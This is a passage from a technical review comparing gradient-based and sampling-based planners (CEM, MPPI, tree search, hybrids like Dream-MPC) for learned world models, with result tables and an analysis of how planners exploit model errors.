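Gradients become usable again if the model accepts mixtures of actions. A network usually receives "left" as the vector $(1,0,0,0)$ and "up" as $(0,1,0,0)$, but it will also compute an output for $(0.5,0.5,0,0)$. Henaff, Whitney and LeCun (2017), in *Model-Based Planning with Discrete and Continuous Actions*, let the planner optimise unrestricted numbers $x_t$ and give the model

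$$\mathrm{softmax}(x_t)_i=\frac{e^{x_{t,i}}}{\sum_j e^{x_{t,j}}},$$

which is always positive and sums to 1. After the gradient steps, they round each mixture to the nearest real action.

The agent can't execute a mixture, so no recorded data show what one would do. Suppose the first of two actions earns a reward of 0 and the second earns 1. A model that receives $p$ as the share of the second action might predict

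$$p+8p(1-p)^2.$$

The model is exact at $p=0$ and $p=1$, so its training error is zero. But at $p\approx0.40$ it predicts a reward of 1.55, more than either action can earn. Gradient steps of moderate size end there from any starting point between 0 and 0.93, and rounding then gives the first action, which earns nothing.

Henaff and colleagues reduced this problem by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to the action vectors while training the model. They added no noise during planning. This trained the model to predict the same outcome for points near a real action as for the action itself, which makes the predicted reward smoother there. The midpoint between two actions is still 2.8 standard deviations from each, so few training points fall near it, and the model's predictions there depend largely on how the network interpolates.

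The main test was a grid with obstacles, on maps that were not in the model's training data. The model was trained on data from an agent that moved at random. The table gives success rates in percent. TRPO trains a policy by trial and error.

| Method | 8 × 8 grid | 16 × 16 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient planner, model trained with noise | 94.0 | 66.4 |
| Gradient planner, model trained without noise | 25.6 | 7.8 |
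| Policy trained to imitate the planner | 91.4 | 52.6 |
| TRPO, results from an earlier study | 86.9 | 33.1 |

Without noise, the planner chose mixtures of actions unlike any training input, and the model predicted falsely high rewards for them. With noise, most optimised actions were close to real ones before rounding. The planner needed about as many passes through the model as MCTS to reach the same accuracy, and it was easier to run in parallel because its starting guesses were separate.

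The method also handles plans that combine continuous and discrete actions. In a second test, a spaceship had to steer to a coloured waypoint using continuous thrust and then choose the signal of the same colour, while a planet's gravity pulled on it. The gradient planner averaged a reward of 11.1, compared with −62.7 for random actions and −19.2 for A2C, another trial-and-error method. A2C learned to avoid the planet but not to visit waypoints. Henaff and colleagues didn't test a sampling planner on this task, though CEM could sample the thrust from a Gaussian and the signal from a probability table.

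*stable-worldmodel* (2026), a software platform for world-model research, includes a similar planner. It optimises the action probabilities directly and, after each gradient step, moves them to the nearest valid set of probabilities. Unlike a softmax, this can give a single action a probability of exactly 1, but the planner still passes through mixtures of actions during optimisation. It then takes the most probable action at each step of the plan or draws one at random.

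### Trees over continuous actions

Tree search can handle continuous actions by sampling a few of them at each state. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) follows Sampled MuZero, a later version of MuZero, by drawing a fixed number of actions from the policy and searching only those. Progressive widening instead adds actions as the search revisits a state. *Gaussian Process Aggregation for Root-Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search with Continuous Actions* (2025) allows $\lfloor cN^\alpha\rfloor$ actions after $N$ visits. With $c=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, a state needs 100 visits before it has ten actions. In *WorldPlanner* (2025), each branch is a short trajectory proposed by a policy, so the tree covers a longer time with fewer decisions.

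*Q-Learning With World Models* (Dong, Jia and colleagues, 2026) combines sampled actions with beam search. A robot's policy proposes several actions, the world model predicts the next states, and the search uses a value function to choose which partial paths to keep. The search tree is kept shallow to limit the build-up of prediction errors. The score for each first action averages two estimates, one from the value function alone and one that includes the predicted future, so an error in the rollout affects only half of the score. The policy and value function learn only from real experience, so the model's errors can lead to a poor choice of action but are never used as training data.

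*Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (Gao, Yang and Kingston, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of tree search with CEM. It uses the original DINO-WM and builds trees with two methods from robot motion planning. RRT picks a random point in the space of latent states, finds the stored state nearest to it and extends the tree from there. States at the edge of the explored region are nearest to many of these points, so the tree spreads outwards. KPIECE divides a simplified version of the space into cells and extends the tree from cells it has rarely visited. Both methods also aim for the goal part of the time. A tree can only return actions it sampled, so a short run of CEM can refine the result.

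Each cell of the table gives the number of problems solved out of 50 and the median planning time for the solved ones. The agent replans in all cases.

| Task | KPIECE refined by CEM | CEM | MPPI | MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 49, 2.4 s | 50, 16.1 s | 49, 4.6 s | 48, 10.0 s |
| Wall | 45, 0.4 s | 44, 1.6 s | 36, 5.1 s | 43, 1.2 s |
| PushT | 49, 3.4 s | 46, 13.3 s | 45, 13.7 s | 31, 3.1 s |
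| Rope | 25, 2.1 s | 23, 28.7 s | 10, 36.9 s | 24, 4.8 s |

The differences in success between KPIECE and CEM are small enough to be due to chance, but KPIECE was about 4 to 14 times faster. Part of the speedup probably comes from stopping as soon as a predicted state is close enough to the goal. Refinement mattered most on PushT, where KPIECE on its own solved 42 problems.

A search tree should help most when the agent first has to move away from the goal, for example to get behind a block before pushing it. On a real robot, Gao and colleagues' planner solved 29 of 30 block-pushing problems, while CEM and MPPI solved 23. It solved nine of the ten problems that needed a detour, while CEM and MPPI solved five. These results fit the expectation, though ten problems is a small sample.

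### Planning at two levels

A planner can also shorten the search by choosing intermediate goals first and then working out the actions between them. Twelve steps with five possible actions at each step allow about 244 million sequences. Once it has chosen the states to reach after steps four and eight, the planner can search three four-step stretches of 625 sequences each, or 1,875 in total.

In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a high-level planner searches over macro-actions, vectors that each stand for several ordinary actions. The first state it predicts becomes the goal for a low-level planner. *Beyond a single latent space* divides planning the same way in Sokoban. Its high-level planner uses Gaussian CEM to search over macro-actions of 16 continuous numbers, and its low-level planner uses the categorical CEM described earlier to find the moves.

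*Hydra* (2026), a navigation system, searches over sequences of learned discrete codes and converts the best one into continuous movement. The paper reports that it plans over 500 times faster than NWM, an earlier navigation model, and attributes this to comparing candidates in latent space without generating images. The speed-up is therefore little evidence about discrete search itself. *Lifting Embodied World Models for Planning and Control* (2026) runs CEM over a small set of high-level action variables and leaves the joint movements to a policy.

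The high-level planner can still choose an intermediate state that the agent cannot reach, much as a planner with free states can. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (2026) searches over the random noise that its high-level model turns into subgoals, which should keep the candidates close to states in the training data. The paper reports a 135 percent improvement over single-level planning across three groups of navigation and manipulation tasks.

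## Which planner finds better plans for the same computation?

A planner's score depends on its world model, its settings and the amount of search, as well as its search method. To compare gradient-based planners with sampling-based ones, researchers have to give both the same trained model and amount of computation, tune both, and run the plans in the real environment or its simulator. Few studies do all of this, and omitting any of it can reverse the result.

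Tuning can change which planner scores higher. Cai and colleagues compared CEM with a version that also takes gradient steps. On one task, where a simulated humanoid has to stand, the gradient version scored 107 points below plain CEM when it used the sampling width tuned for plain CEM, but 60 points above when it used a width and step size tuned for it.

How well a plan works when executed matters as much as its predicted cost. The gradient steps improved the predicted cost on 51 of the 52 models in that study, but on 42 of them the average result in the simulator hardly changed. Comparing only predicted costs would have favoured gradients on almost every model.

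The cost also has to match how much of each plan the agent executes. Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, studied agents that replan before the end of their $H$-step plans. If the cost depends only on the state at step $H$, it depends on a state that the agent never reaches under that plan. They repaired performance on PushT and TwoRoom by scoring the state at the end of the executed part instead. A poor result can therefore come from the cost even when the model or the search seems to be at fault.

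### Model calls and elapsed time

"The same computation" can mean the same number of model calls or the same elapsed time. A sampling planner can score all its candidates in one batch, and with a small network this takes hardly longer than scoring one. Gradient steps have to run one after another, because each starts from the actions the previous one produced.

Spieler and Behnke timed several planners on one RTX 4090 graphics card. In the first three rows of the table, the planners use recurrent world models learned from images. In the last two, they use a smaller model that receives the robot's state directly. Dream-MPC, described below, is Spieler and Behnke's own gradient planner.

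| Planner | Model evaluations per decision | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| CEM in PlaNet | 120,000 | 31 ms |
| Grad-MPC | 120,000 | 196 ms |
| Dream-MPC with Dreamer | 75 | 45 ms |
| MPPI with BMPC | 9,216 | 18.8 ms |
| Dream-MPC with BMPC | 15 | 18.2 ms |

With the same number of evaluations, Grad-MPC took six times as long as CEM. Dream-MPC used 1,600 times fewer evaluations than CEM and was still slower. In the last two rows, a 600-fold reduction in evaluations saved 3 percent of the time. Some of the delay arose because PyTorch lacked a batched version of one operation needed for the recurrent model's gradients. Fewer evaluations could still matter on a robot's onboard computer, which can do much less work in parallel, but these timings don't test that.

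Each extra sample adds noticeable time when the model is large enough to occupy the whole graphics card. In *Semantic World Models*, Berg, Zhu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a vision-language model with three billion parameters to answer questions about the future, such as whether a block will touch another after a given series of actions. Their planner searches for actions that make the desired answers likely. On one card, MPPI took 4.48 seconds to score 128 candidates in eight rounds, while ten gradient steps on a single candidate took 1.56 seconds. That is 35 milliseconds per sample and 156 per gradient step, so one step took about as long as four or five samples.

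Berg and colleagues used 5,760 candidates for their main MPPI results. They say planning time grows roughly in proportion to the number of candidates, which would mean each plan took more than three minutes. MPPI succeeded in 97 to 100 percent of trials on simple reaching and separating tasks, but they considered it too slow for harder tasks and used gradients there. They therefore did not compare the two planners on the same hard task.

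### The first hybrids, 2020 to 2023

Sampling and gradients have complementary weaknesses, so it makes sense to combine them. Bharadhwaj, Xie and Shkurti (2020), in *Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization*, put gradient steps inside CEM. In each round, their planner takes one gradient step on every candidate, ranks the candidates and refits the Gaussian to the best ones. It keeps the best candidates to improve further and replaces the rest with new samples.

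They first tested the hybrid on a point mass that had to reach a region of high reward, using the simulation's exact derivatives. With one soft obstacle, CEM's reward fell sharply as the number of action dimensions rose from 2 to 20, while the gradient planner's did not. With several obstacles and contacts ten times as stiff, the gradient planner got stuck, and the hybrid found better plans.

The three planners ran for the same number of rounds with 20 candidates per round, but they did not use the same amount of computation. Computing a gradient requires a forward pass through the model and a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. The hybrid also has to score each candidate again after changing it, so it did roughly four times as much work as CEM. Some of its lead could have come from the extra computation.

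The results with learned models were less clear. Bharadhwaj and colleagues put the hybrid into PlaNet, an agent that learns a latent world model from images and normally plans with CEM. Rewards improved significantly on two simulated control tasks from OpenAI Gym, but the differences on four from the DeepMind Control Suite were not significant. Each experiment had only three training runs.

CEM-GD, which Huang and colleagues published in 2021, uses gradients more sparingly. Cai and colleagues describe it as sampling one batch of action sequences at each decision and improving only the best one by gradient descent.

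In 2023, *Gradient-based Planning with World Models* removed CEM from PlaNet altogether. The table compares its planner, Grad-MPC, with the original after 100,000 steps of experience. Each score is the average return (total reward in an episode) with its standard deviation.

| Task | PlaNet with CEM | PlaNet with Grad-MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 563 ± 73 | 470 ± 55 |
| Reacher | 82 ± 174 | 663 ± 25 |
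| Finger Spin | 560 ± 77 | 660 ± 32 |
| Walker Walk | 221 ± 43 | 237 ± 56 |
| Cheetah Run | 165 ± 123 | 184 ± 81 |

Grad-MPC did much better on Reacher, and the differences on the last two tasks are too small to favour either planner. But each planner collected the training data for its own model. A planner that reaches the target early collects better data about the target, which improves its model and its later plans. The table therefore compares two ways of training an agent and can't show which planner is better on a given model.

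Spieler and Behnke compared the same two planners on Cheetah Run and three tasks that are not in the table. Grad-MPC scored higher than PlaNet's CEM on Walker Run (382 to 228) but lower on Cheetah Run (438 to 535). Both planners scored close to zero on two harder tasks, swinging up a two-link pendulum and making a one-legged robot hop. Each method therefore won some of the early comparisons, mostly in small experiments and without matched computation.

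### Dream-MPC: five plans and one gradient step

Grad-MPC starts from a thousand random action sequences. Dream-MPC starts from five that a trained policy proposes. At each decision it does the following:

1. Run the policy inside the world model to get five sequences of three actions each.
2. Mix in the previous plan, shifted by one step. The new starting action is $0.1\,\tilde a + 0.9\,\hat a$, where $\tilde a$ comes from the old plan and $\hat a$ from the policy.
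3. Take one gradient step on each sequence.
4. Execute the first action of the sequence with the best score.

The score is the predicted reward over three steps plus a learned value for everything after that, as in TD-MPC2, minus a penalty for uncertainty. Several value networks estimate the value of the same state. The penalty is 0.01 times the mean of their estimates times the standard deviation, so a plan scores lower when the estimates differ.

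Spieler and Behnke tested Dream-MPC on 24 tasks, eight from each of three collections. They changed only the planner in trained agents, so both planners used the same model. The agents were TD-MPC2 and BMPC, an extension of TD-MPC2 whose policy is much stronger because it learns by imitating the planner. The table gives average returns for the first two collections and success rates for the third.

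| Agent and planner | DeepMind Control | HumanoidBench | Meta-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, policy alone | 367 | 224 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2, Dream-MPC | 433 | 379 | 0.62 |
| TD-MPC2, MPPI | 657 | 761 | 0.67 |
| BMPC, policy alone | 706 | 428 | 0.83 |
| BMPC, Dream-MPC | 725 | 874 | 0.79 |
| BMPC, MPPI | 711 | 769 | 0.58 |

With TD-MPC2's weak policy, Dream-MPC improved on the policy but did much worse than MPPI in the first two collections. Dream-MPC's five sequences are all likely to be poor when they come from a poor policy, and one gradient step can't move them far. MPPI also draws samples that don't come from the policy. With BMPC's strong policy, Dream-MPC beat MPPI in all three collections.

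The margins with BMPC need cautious interpretation, because the policy alone was already within 19 points of the best planner on DeepMind Control. On Meta-World it beat both planners, but Dream-MPC only narrowly: the success rates correspond to 20 successful agents out of 24 for the policy, 19 for Dream-MPC and 14 for MPPI. HumanoidBench gives the best evidence for the gradient planner, which beat MPPI on seven of eight tasks, once by a single point. Its average there depends heavily on the Reach task, where scores are in the thousands.

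The count of 15 model evaluations also excludes most of the computation behind a plan. BMPC's policy is good because it learned to imitate plans that MPPI computed during training, and Dream-MPC uses the results of that earlier search when it acts. Searching during training is worthwhile for an agent that will face the same task many times, but an agent with a new goal image may have no such policy.

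#### Which parts matter

Spieler and Behnke removed parts of Dream-MPC from trained BMPC agents. The table shows returns for two of their four test tasks.

| Version | Humanoid Run | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Full Dream-MPC | 531 | 4,348 |
| Without the uncertainty penalty | 524 | 4,239 |
| Without the gradient step | 496 | 2,362 |
| Policy alone | 458 | 2,117 |
| Without the policy | 7 | 842 |

The policy is necessary on both tasks. Without it, the planner failed completely on Humanoid Run, even with 512 random starting sequences and five gradient steps on each. The gradient step accounts for nearly all of the improvement over the policy alone on Reach and about half of it on Humanoid Run. The rest comes from choosing the best of five policy samples.

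The uncertainty penalty made little difference here, which fits the finding that BMPC's value estimates have smaller errors. The penalty and reusing the previous plan both mattered more when Dream-MPC chose the actions during training. In those experiments, Dream-MPC roughly matched MPPI overall but did slightly worse on high-dimensional tasks, which Spieler and Behnke attribute to a lack of exploration.

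Taking a gradient step from a policy's actions doesn't always improve them. The planner from *Gradient-based Planning with World Models* that starts from a policy raised scores on two tasks with rare rewards. But when Spieler and Behnke tested it on four other tasks with Dreamer, an agent that trains a policy inside its world model, it scored below Dreamer's own policy on three of them. On Cheetah Run, it scored 591 against the policy's 751. They attribute this to the planner's one-step horizon. Dream-MPC with a horizon of 15 scored 836 on the same task, and a version that combined the policy with CEM scored 674.

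### Gradient steps or more samples: 52 models

Dream-MPC and MPPI differ in how many candidates they use, how they start and what objective they optimise, so comparing them can't isolate the value of a gradient. Cai and colleagues designed their study to isolate it. They held computation fixed and asked whether CEM should use some of it for gradients or all of it for sampling.

The comparison used 52 trained TD-MPC2 models covering 32 DeepMind Control tasks. The gradient version runs four rounds. In each round, it draws 192 sequences of three actions, copies the eight best, takes two gradient steps on each copy and scores the copies again. It then picks the 32 elites from the copies and the original candidates together. A bad gradient step does no direct harm, because the unchanged original is still a candidate.

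Cai and colleagues counted one planning unit for scoring a sequence and three for a gradient. Both planners also score the policy's proposal once, so the budget is

$$1+4\,[192+8\,(2\times3+1)]=993=1+4\times248.$$

Plain CEM therefore gets 248 samples per round instead of 192. The researchers tuned both planners' sampling widths and the gradient step size on eight episodes, then tested each planner on 32 other episodes in the simulator.

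Before this comparison, the models were divided into two groups by *model gain*, which is how much gradient steps lower the predicted cost of the chosen plan compared with plain CEM. In the ten models with the highest model gain, gradient steps raised the return by an average of 67.8 points (95 percent confidence interval 31.9 to 103.6), or about 9 percent over plain CEM's average of 726. In the other 42 models, the average increase in return was 0.2 points (interval −2.9 to 3.4).

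Nine of the ten high-gain models control a humanoid or a dog, the two bodies with the most joints. The tenth controls a swimming fish and gained only half a point. Some of the other 42 models appear to have lost points, which their average does not show. One of three models for a hopping robot lost 41 points and another gained 16, though both figures are uncertain.

The average gain is small partly because many of the 42 models had little room for improvement. Returns on these tasks can't exceed 1,000, and plain CEM already scored above 900 with 19 of the models. But gradient steps didn't always help when CEM scored lower. With three models for swinging up a two-link pendulum, CEM scored between 636 and 682, and gradient steps changed these scores by less than two points. Each plan for this task has only three numbers, so CEM can search the options thoroughly without gradients.

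#### A rule that failed on new models

Model gain did not reliably predict how much gradient steps improve return. A reliable prediction would be useful because a planner can compute model gain without acting in the environment, and so could judge beforehand whether the steps are worth the computation. In the first 28 models, the rank correlation between model gain and improvement in return was 0.82. Cai and colleagues then settled on their predictions before testing 24 new models, and the correlation fell to 0.16, which could easily be chance.

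Most of the new models had improvements close to zero. The order among these models is largely noise, but a rank test weights it as heavily as the large differences. A simpler rule, that a model gain above 0.1 means an improvement of more than ten points, was right for 22 of the 24 models, though predicting an improvement of ten points or less for every model would have been right for 20.

The correlation across all 52 models in the final comparison was 0.51, but it fell to about 0.24 after the researchers accounted for either the number of action dimensions or the type of body. Model gain may therefore mostly identify humanoids and dogs, which doesn't require running a planner. The researchers also based the split into two groups partly on results they had already seen from the first 28 models. However, four of the ten high-gain models came from the later set, and their average improvement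 in the final comparison was 50 points, so hindsight alone doesn't explain the result.

#### The price in time

The planners took different amounts of time to use the same number of planning units. When they controlled one simulated robot, a decision took 8 milliseconds with plain CEM and 41 with gradient steps. In each round, CEM makes one pass through the model, while the gradient version scores the samples, takes two gradient steps and scores the copies, all in sequence. With 32 episodes running at once, the GPU had more parallel work to do, and the times were closer, at about 25 and 41 milliseconds.

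For a single robot, plain CEM could therefore have run about five searches in the time the gradient version needed for one. The study shows that the gradient version finds better plans for the humanoid and the dog with the same number of planning units, but nobody has tested whether plain CEM would match it given the same amount of time.

The study is also relevant to the choice between the two early hybrids. The planner from 2020 uses gradients to improve candidates in every round, so they can influence where CEM samples next, whereas CEM-GD uses them only to improve the result of the search. In a smaller test under earlier settings, Cai and colleagues saved all the gradient steps for the end of the search. This did slightly better than the full method on the dog, and the humanoid result was too uncertain to show which was better. Using gradients in every round may therefore be unnecessary.

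### Why high-dimensional plans favour gradients

We would expect this pattern by body type if the number of dimensions matters. Suppose the predicted cost falls steadily in one direction and stays the same in all others. Each candidate is the mean plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $D$ numbers. The best of 248 candidates is about $2.8\sigma$ from the mean in the useful direction, whatever $D$ is. But its total distance from the mean is about $\sigma\sqrt D$, because the noise also moves it in all the other directions. A gradient step of the same length goes entirely in the useful direction.

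| Plan | Numbers in the plan | Best of 248 samples | One gradient step of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-link pendulum | 3 | 2.8σ | 1.7σ |
| Humanoid | 63 | 2.8σ | 7.9σ |
| Dog | 114 | 2.8σ | 10.7σ |

The gradient step does better once a plan has more than about eight numbers, and it uses three planning units instead of 248. Real cost functions are curved, so a step this long would usually overshoot. On the running humanoid, steps of 0.02 per action coordinate improved the predicted return of candidates in an early test, while steps of 0.05 made it worse. Useful steps are therefore much shorter than those in the table, which reduces the gradient step's advantage. CEM also repeats its search and averages over many elites.

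The humanoid and the dog also differ from the other bodies in how hard they are to balance, so this comparison can't show how much of the effect is due to dimension. Bharadhwaj and colleagues provided independent evidence that dimension matters in a 2020 point-mass experiment that changed only the number of dimensions. In GRASP's PushT tests, plain gradient descent also overtook CEM when plans grew from 40 to 50 actions, which raised the number of values to optimise from 80 to 100, although those tests measured success inside the model.

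### Why the horizon pulls the other way

A longer plan has more numbers to optimise, which should favour gradients, but it also makes the gradients less reliable. Spieler and Behnke compared gradients from a simulator with gradients from a learned model on a pendulum, for horizons of 1 to 20 steps. The simulator's gradients became noisier at longer horizons but didn't explode, while the variance of the learned model's gradients grew much faster. The useful signal in the gradients dropped markedly beyond ten steps for Grad-MPC, which starts from random actions, but was more stable for Dream-MPC, which starts from the policy.

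Besides supplying a plan that is already fairly good, the policy seems to start the search where the model's derivatives are better behaved. The pendulum is a small problem, so the size of this effect in a model such as DINO-WM is unknown.

Dream-MPC's main tests and the 52-model study both used a horizon of three steps, with a learned value function to estimate what came after. This is close to the best case for gradient descent, because the gradient passes through very few model steps. The results may not hold for a planner that has only a goal image and must plan 25 actions ahead, since its gradient passes through more model steps and it has no value function.

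Contact can also make the cost rough, and a better model doesn't always help. In the 2020 experiments with stiff obstacles, the pure gradient planner failed even with exact derivatives. When the roughness comes from the model, training can reduce it, and some of the methods in a later section improve gradient planning.

### The starting point can outweigh the search method

Berg and colleagues directly tested how the starting actions affect gradient planning on three block-pushing tasks, with 50 trials per task. The planner began from either random actions or actions proposed by a policy trained on expert demonstrations.

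| Task | Policy alone | Gradients from random actions | Gradients from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow pentagon to red moon | 18% | 46% | 86% |
| Red moon to green star | 18% | 50% | 80% |
| Yellow star to blue cube | 16% | 58% | 84% |

Gradient descent from random actions did much better than the policy, so the model's derivatives were informative even far from a good plan. Starting from the policy's actions added another 26 to 40 points, although the policy itself failed more than four times out of five. So a starting plan can help without succeeding, perhaps because it brings the robot near the right block, where small changes to the push affect the outcome.

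The number of gradient steps may explain why this differs from Dream-MPC's results, in which a weak policy wasn't enough. Berg and colleagues took 10 or 20 steps per plan, while Dream-MPC takes one. More steps give the planner more chance to move away from a poor start. Spieler and Behnke report that extra steps also helped Dream-MPC with TD-MPC2, though they required more computation.

The Dream-MPC results also seem to conflict with those of Cai and colleagues. With TD-MPC2, Dream-MPC did worst on the humanoid and the dog, the bodies on which gradient steps helped Cai and colleagues most. On Dog Walk, it scored 389, while MPPI scored 933. But Dream-MPC replaces hundreds of samples with five policy proposals, whereas Cai and colleagues kept 192 samples in every round and used gradients to improve the best eight. With a weak policy, gradients appear to be useful in addition to a broad search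 but not in place of one. The two groups also used different trained models for some tasks, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

### Differences between sampling planners

Comparisons between gradients and CEM also depend on which version of CEM the researchers use. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) tested a version of iCEM on DINO-WM and on one of the models released with *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Like the original iCEM, this version reused some elites and returned the best sequence it had found. Both planners drew 300 candidates in each of 30 rounds.

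On a pushing task, iCEM fully solved 71 episodes with DINO-WM and 78 with the other model, compared with 62 and 68 for CEM. With DINO-WM, iCEM solved 13 episodes that CEM failed and failed four that CEM solved, a difference that is just significant at the 5 percent level. iCEM's changes to CEM require no extra model calls, so a gradient planner that beats basic CEM by a few points might not beat iCEM.

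*Skill-JEPA* (2026) reports the opposite for LeWM. With 9,000 model evaluations per plan, iCEM and MPPI did worse than CEM on most tasks. On Reacher with goals 80 steps away, CEM succeeded in 70 percent of trials and iCEM in 8 percent. The two studies used different models and tasks, and iCEM combines several changes to CEM that researchers can adopt separately. Because CEM and iCEM are so similar, the large gap on Reacher suggests that iCEM's settings didn't suit the task.

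The same study also replaced raw actions with learned skills, a compressed set of actions that makes a random draw more likely to be a sensible movement. This shrank the gap between the best and worst of four sampling planners on TwoRoom from 40 points to 17. On Reacher, predictive sampling, which draws its candidates once and returns the best, reached 76 percent with these skills while CEM reached 69, so even 30 rounds of refinement may add nothing when the first samples are already good.

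## Why does a planner pick out the model's mistakes?

The predicted cost of a plan $a$ is its true cost plus the model's error:

$$\hat c(a)=c(a)+e(a).$$

The planner compares plans only by their predicted cost $\hat c$, so it may choose a plan because the model underestimates that plan's cost. Researchers call this model exploitation. It happens even if the model's errors average to zero.

To see why, let $a^\star$ be the candidate with the lowest predicted cost and $b$ the one with the lowest true cost. The planner chose $a^\star$, so $c(a^\star)+e(a^\star)\le c(b)+e(b)$. Rearranging gives

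$$e(b)-e(a^\star)\;\ge\;c(a^\star)-c(b)\;\ge\;0.$$

The chosen plan's error is therefore never higher than that of the truly best plan, $b$. The errors do not affect which plan is $b$, so its error averages zero, and the chosen plan's error averages less than zero whenever errors sometimes lead the planner to a worse plan. The inequality also means that if no candidate's error is larger than $\varepsilon$ in either direction, the chosen plan's true cost is at most $2\varepsilon$ higher than the best plan's.

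*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where people rank options by estimated values such as the net present value of an investment. Suppose three options have the same true value and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The true value of the option with the highest estimate is then 0.85 below its estimate on average. This average shortfall is 0.54 if the true values are one standard deviation apart, and only 0.07 if they are three apart, because errors then rarely change the choice. These figures come from the paper's 2007 correction. The original reported 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a faulty simulation.

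### The effect of more candidates

A planner compares far more than three options. The released CEM planner for DINO-WM draws 300 candidates in each of 30 rounds, or 9,000 in a whole search. If all candidates have the same true cost and the model's errors are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the model underestimates the cost of the candidate with the lowest predicted cost by about $2.9\sigma$ on average among 300 candidates, and by about $3.8\sigma$ among 9,000.

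The figure for 9,000 is a rough guide, because CEM draws each new batch near the best candidates of the last one. If the model's error is similar for similar plans, a narrow batch contains fewer independent errors than its size suggests. But CEM can also follow an error that grows steadily in one direction. Suppose the error grows this way, a plan has 50 numbers, the true cost is the same everywhere, and CEM keeps the best tenth of each batch. The underestimate at the centre of the samples then grows by about $1.75\sigma$ in the first round, where $\sigma$ is the spread of errors in the first batch, and by nearly as much in each of the next few. After three rounds it is about $5\sigma$, which is more than 9,000 independent draws would find. Each number in the plan has moved by only 0.7 of its original sampling width, so no single action has to look unusual.

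### How much of a predicted advantage is real?

True costs usually differ between candidates, so part of any predicted advantage is real. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the true costs, and suppose that true costs and errors are normal and independent. For two candidates, the difference in true cost has variance $2\tau^2$ and the difference in error has variance $2\sigma^2$. The best estimate of the real difference, given the predicted one, is therefore

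$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta c\mid\Delta\hat c]=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,\Delta\hat c.$$

The fraction is the share of a predicted advantage that carries over to the true cost. It falls as the search narrows, because the candidates' true costs become more alike while the model's errors may not shrink as fast. The table uses the formula to compare the best of 300 candidates with the average candidate.

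| Spread of true costs | Share that is real | Real advantage | Advantage due to error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau=3\sigma$ | 90% | $8.2\sigma$ | $0.9\sigma$ |
| $\tau=\sigma$ | 50% | $2.0\sigma$ | $2.0\sigma$ |
| $\tau=0.3\sigma$ | 8% | $0.2\sigma$ | $2.8\sigma$ |

Tian and colleagues measured this share for DINO-WM on Wall by executing 50 candidates from one CEM round in the simulator. In round 10, an average of 85 percent of the difference in predicted cost between candidates carried over to the true cost. By round 20, the average was 44 percent, so more than half of the predicted difference was model error.

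Smith and Winkler's remedy for disappointment is a Bayesian correction of each estimate for its likely error. In the simple case above, that means multiplying each predicted advantage by the share that is real. If $\sigma$ is the same for all candidates, this makes the predictions more accurate but doesn't change their order, so the planner picks the same plan. The choice changes only if the planner knows that some predictions are less reliable than others. Suppose one plan looks better than average by 2 with $\sigma=\tau/2$, and another by 3 with $\sigma=2\tau$. The corrected advantages are 1.6 and 0.6, so the planner now picks the first plan instead of the second.

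### Which errors does more search make worse?

With independent normal errors, more search makes the prediction more optimistic but doesn't make the plan worse on average. Every row of the table still shows a real advantage, however small. The true cost can rise during a search only if the errors have some other pattern.

A systematic bias can cause this. If the model underestimates every plan by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change and the bias is harmless. A bias that depends on the action is different. Take the earlier system that moves by $2u$ when the model predicts $u$, with a single push, a goal at 3 and no effort penalty:

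| Push | Predicted cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 |

A search that starts near zero first improves the plan, then passes the true optimum at 1.5 and continues to 3, where the outcome is as bad as doing nothing. Stopping early would help here, but the predicted cost falls all the way, so it can't be used to decide when to stop.

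Tian and colleagues traced DINO-WM's failures on Wall to a bias of this kind. In the images of the released training data, the agent moves two units per unit of action, but in the stored positions it moves one. The model learned both rates, so it predicts half the true change in position for each action. CEM exploits this error by choosing actions that are too large.

A model's errors can be much larger outside its training data than within it, and a wider search is more likely to find one of these large errors. Suppose the model is usually accurate to within $\sigma$, but underestimates the cost of one candidate in 1,000 by $10\sigma$. This raises the mean squared error over all candidates by only a tenth. A batch of 300 contains such a candidate 26 percent of the time, while 9,000 independent draws almost certainly contain one. If true costs have a spread of $\sigma$, the flawed candidate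 will nearly always have the lowest predicted cost, although its true cost is likely to be close to average. A larger search then loses most of the improvement that a smaller one would have found.

### Errors that grow over a rollout

A world model also has a way of producing large errors from small ones. As *SkyJEPA* (2026), a paper on controlling quadrotor drones, explains, each prediction in a rollout starts from a state that earlier errors have already shifted. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, bounded the resulting error. If a single prediction is never off by more than $\Delta$, the error after $n$ steps is at most

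$$\Delta\,(1+K+K^2+\dots+K^{n-1}).$$

Here $K$ is a Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states. The bound uses the smaller of the model's constant and the real system's. With $\Delta=0.01$ and 25 steps, the bound is 0.05 for $K=0.8$, 0.25 for $K=1$ and 4.7 for $K=1.2$. A deterministic linear model can reach the bound.

How quickly prediction errors compound depends heavily on the system. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, trained networks on simulated linear systems with three state variables. In stable systems, where disturbances die away, the error soon levelled off. In systems close to instability it grew quickly, and in unstable systems it diverged too fast to plot.

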